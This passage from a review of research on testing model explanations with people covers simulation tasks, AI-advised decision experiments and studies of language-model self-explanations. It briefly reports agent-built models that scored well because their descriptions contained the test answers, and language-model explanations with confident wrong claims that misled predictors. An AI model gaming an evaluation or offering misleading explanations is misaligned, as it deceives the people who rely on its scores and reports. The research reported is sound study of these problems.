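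Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, automated that decision for each user. They trained 92 models of demand for shared bicycles, all with similar accuracy, and displayed each as a set of graphs. Users rated how helpful the graphs were, and an algorithm used the ratings to choose what to show next, balancing models similar to those they had rated highly against unfamiliar ones. The 53 people who received a personalized model ended up with 44 different ones. Assigning the models at random would have produced about 40, so this is not strong evidence of individual taste, though Rosenberger and colleagues report that individuals' ratings were fairly consistent. People with personalized models drew no better conclusions from them than a control group with random ones, and did not find them significantly easier to use.

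Vallon, Overman and colleagues ran a smaller test with doctors in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025). Six clinicians compared two similarly accurate models of survival after prostate cancer treatment, using charts of the features that most affected each prediction. One model followed rules based on clinical experience, such as that survival should not improve as the cancer stage rises. Across 216 patients, the clinicians could tell the models apart more easily when the charts differed more. Vallon and colleagues wanted to know whether such choices could one day help train a model, but did not use them to train one. Their participants were much closer to the intended users than the lab's had been, but they judged whether a model's reasoning made medical sense, not how quickly they could follow it.

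None of these projects adopted the lab's measure of response time. Asking people which model they prefer is easier than timing them, and their preferences can reflect things that speed does not, such as whether a doctor finds a model's reasoning plausible. But people may prefer one model to another without using it any better, as the bicycle study illustrates.

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the simulation task to a language model instead of people. An AI agent repeatedly rewrote the code for a model, and the language model tried to answer questions about that model's predictions from a printed description alone. The score was the share of questions it answered correctly. This made it practical to evaluate hundreds of models, and many of the new ones were both more accurate and easier for the language model to simulate than standard models. However, some scored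 well because their descriptions contained the answers to the test questions. Singh and colleagues discovered this by using a separate set of questions. They designed the score to measure how well AI agents can read a model, and leave open whether it also measures how well people can.

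## Whether simple tests predict how people do with real decisions

Lage and colleagues had not yet linked the results of their crowd studies to the reasons people want explanations, such as finding a model's errors and deciding when to trust it. This link became more important because they advised using only the simulation task, and a simple test is of little use to a designer if explanations that do well on it don't help people with real decisions. Colleagues at Harvard and a team at Microsoft looked for the link, and both found cases where it was missing.

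### Predicting an AI's verdict and taking its advice

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether simple tasks predict how people do with real decisions. It cites the lab's 2019 study as an example of research that asks people to simulate a model instead of making decisions with its help.

The researchers showed workers on Mechanical Turk 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong about six of them. In the simplified task, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people for this task and kept 183, excluding those who failed basic questions such as what color the sky is. In the decision task, another group judged the meals themselves. The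 researchers recruited 113 people for this task and kept 102, of whom 65 received the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 received recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

Everyone who received explanations saw two kinds, each for half the meals. One kind showed four photographs of plates that the AI identified as similar. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized. The researchers call the lists deductive because people reason from general facts about ingredients to a conclusion about the plate. The lists were not if-then rules like the lab's, however. Either kind of explanation could expose an error. For example, one set of photographs showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

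| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's verdicts trusted and preferred the examples, while people who made the decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Yet the decision-makers caught more of the AI's errors when they saw examples. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

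The researchers attribute the reversal to mental effort. Someone who has to predict the AI must study its explanation, but someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. Participants in the simplified task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people making decisions may have avoided working through them. In a follow-up, 11 people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as most people in the simplified task had. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely, but they also differed from the Turk workers in other ways, so the follow-up only weakly supports the mental-effort account.

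The evidence against ratings is stronger than the evidence against simulation. Even within the decision task, participants rated the worse explanation higher. Simulation accuracy was 64% for both kinds of explanation, so it failed to show a difference but didn't favor the worse one. Simulation may also have been a poor measure of understanding here. Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored about 75%. Participants couldn't use this shortcut on the lab's alien questions.

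The experiment challenges the lab's recommendation to rely on simulation and its suggestion that difficulty ratings might suffice. It doesn't contradict the finding that extra chunks slowed people more than extra lines did, because it compared kinds of explanation without varying their length or complexity.

Members of Doshi-Velez's group replied in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021). They point out that researchers often have no access to the real decisions that motivate their work, so the "actual" task in such a comparison is also a stand-in. On this view, the meal experiments tested whether one simplified task predicts another. They add that doing well on a decision does not explicitly correspond to understanding the model. Both points are fair, but the second also counts against simplified tasks. If people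 can understand a model and still decide badly with it, a designer who wants better decisions has to measure the decisions.

### Easy to simulate but no easier to correct

Some earlier experiments come closer to the lab's question because they varied a model's complexity. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the fixed numbers, and others saw only the model's predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented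 the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each of 12 apartments, those with a model guessed its prediction, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. As the researchers expected, people guessed the predictions of the visible two-feature model most accurately. But they followed its predictions no more closely than those of the hidden eight-feature model, even though most would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

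The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the model's numbers corrected this prediction less than people who could not. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the numbers also made less accurate estimates. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, had similar results.

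The mental-effort explanation for the meal experiments does not fit this result well, because these participants had to think about the model to guess its prediction before every estimate, and they still missed the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those with a visible model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the numbers essentially disappeared. A warning about an unusual case may therefore help people more than being able to simulate the model.

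People were worst at simulating the eight-feature model when they could see all its numbers, and in both of the first two experiments they also made the least accurate price estimates with it. This suggests that a model people struggle to simulate may also be hard to use, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, so it needs confirming. Good simulation scores were less useful for predicting performance, since people simulated the visible two-feature model well but their final estimates were no more accurate with it.

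### A different test for generative models

The lab's next test of understanding no longer used simulation, partly because the task did not suit the models. Ross and colleagues studied generative models, which turn a short list of numbers into something larger, such as an image. These models don't produce a verdict for a person to predict. To understand one, a person needs to know what each number does.

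They gave participants a target image to rebuild and a slider for each number. As participants moved the sliders, their image changed and the screen showed how closely it matched the target. Someone who has worked out that one slider controls size and another rotation can set each in turn, while someone who hasn't must experiment. Participants who had not matched the target after 30 seconds, or 45 for harder images, could skip to the next one.

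The researchers checked the task using models whose difficulty they thought they knew. In the easy models, each slider controlled one property. The hard ones were autoencoders, neural networks that learn their own way of compressing data and often mix several properties in one slider. With simple shapes, people rebuilt 75% of targets using the easy model and 15% using the autoencoder. With wavy lines on a chart, the figures were 83% and 34%.

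Other participants did a task closer to simulation. They saw an image and judged whether one hidden slider was low, medium or high, using sample images as a guide. Their scores did not reliably separate the models. In one version with the wavy lines, participants even did better with the autoencoder (81% correct) than with the easy model (65%). People who talked through the task said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the slider did. Some questions were also unfair to the easy model. A shape turned almost a full circle looks like one that has hardly turned, so "high" and "low" rotation were nearly impossible to tell apart.

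The researchers then tested seven models on handwritten digits with 105 participants. People rebuilt 35% of the targets using an autoencoder with ten sliders, and 71% using a model with a separate control for choosing the digit. The real gap may be larger, because the researchers excluded people who failed on every image, which removed 58% of those given the autoencoder but only 12% of those given the other model.

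These results are good evidence that rebuilding images measures understanding better than guessing a slider's position. They do not connect understanding to real decisions, since few people need to rebuild an image with sliders. The task also depends on a sensible measure of similarity, and eight of the ten people who did the digit task while thinking aloud complained that the match score differed from their own impression.

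### Aliens with an AI adviser

Doshi-Velez later studied AI-assisted decisions with several of the researchers behind the meal experiments. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) uses the lab's alien patients again. Participants still chose a medicine using a decision set, but now the rules were the alien's treatment plan, and a simulated AI recommended what to prescribe.

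The researchers based the task on the 2019 study and changed it in three ways. Every set of rules included intermediate symptoms, which the lab had earlier called explicit chunks. Two medicines could be correct, with one treating more of the symptoms than the other. Questions could be easy or hard, but both kinds looked alike. The AI explained its advice by naming an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, such as low blood pressure, and participants could check this against the rules. It recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

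In the first experiment, with 159 people after exclusions, participants alternated between working with and without a timer. After working with the timer, they stayed fast without it. The second experiment therefore assigned each of its 316 participants to one condition. Among people who saw the advice before answering, the timer cut the average time per question from 76 to 41 seconds, while accuracy was 74% with the timer and 77% without it. However, with the timer they gave the same answer as the AI in 59% of the cases where its advice was wrong or second-best, up from 41% without it.

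When an AI offers an answer, response time is harder to interpret as a measure of how easy something is to understand, because a person can be quick and correct by copying the AI. In the lab's crowd studies, people had to work through the rules to answer reliably, so a quick correct answer usually meant that the rules were easy to apply. The alien task revealed copying because the researchers knew when the AI was wrong and counted how often people agreed with it anyway.

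Swaroop and colleagues did not test whether the lab's kinds of complexity affect such decisions. They kept the number and length of lines similar in easy and hard questions. They also acknowledge that all the necessary information was on the screen, whereas a doctor in an emergency room draws on prior knowledge and faces real consequences.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), which Doshi-Velez also co-authored, measured what people had learned when they no longer had the AI's help. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, first alone, then with or without an AI, and then alone again. Ordinary explanations gave the reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive ones compared that choice with the exercise that a model of earlier participants' answers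 predicted most people would pick.

After adjusting for how well people did at the start, those who had seen these contrastive explanations got 47% of the final questions right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had no AI. While the AI was advising them, though, accuracy was similar with the two kinds of explanation, at 56% and 58%. With either kind, people followed bad advice 58% of the time. The researchers suggest that one reason is that whenever the AI was wrong, the explanation compared its advice with an even worse alternative, which made the advice look good.

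Researchers needed to measure skill to detect that it had improved, and accuracy during the task to detect how often people followed bad advice. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned, so asking them could not replace measuring their skill.

### Simulation tests for language models

Few other researchers have tested explanations on people at all. Suh and colleagues found that nearly half of the papers whose titles or abstracts suggested such a test had not run one. Of those that had, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether an explanation seemed explainable, or whether it was better than an obviously flawed one, so they relied on the kind of opinion that proved misleading in the meal experiments.

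Simulation has also become a common test of the explanations that language models give for their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers an answer from GPT-4, by then an old model, and asked them to predict its answer to a related yes-or-no question. People predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation of the first answer and 63.4% of the time with it. The difference, about 14 correct predictions out of 700, could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Sometimes a persuasive detail in the explanation led people to abandon a correct prediction.

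Hong and Roth cite Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper for the idea of simulation but do not build on the lab's experiments. They also had language models make the same predictions, which agreed with people's about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing on yes-or-no questions. This is a reason to be cautious about the many tests that now use a language model in place of a person.

Such tests have also produced conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanations helped a separate model predict its behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that two models' ordinary explanations gave no such help. After the two models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones,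 because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.
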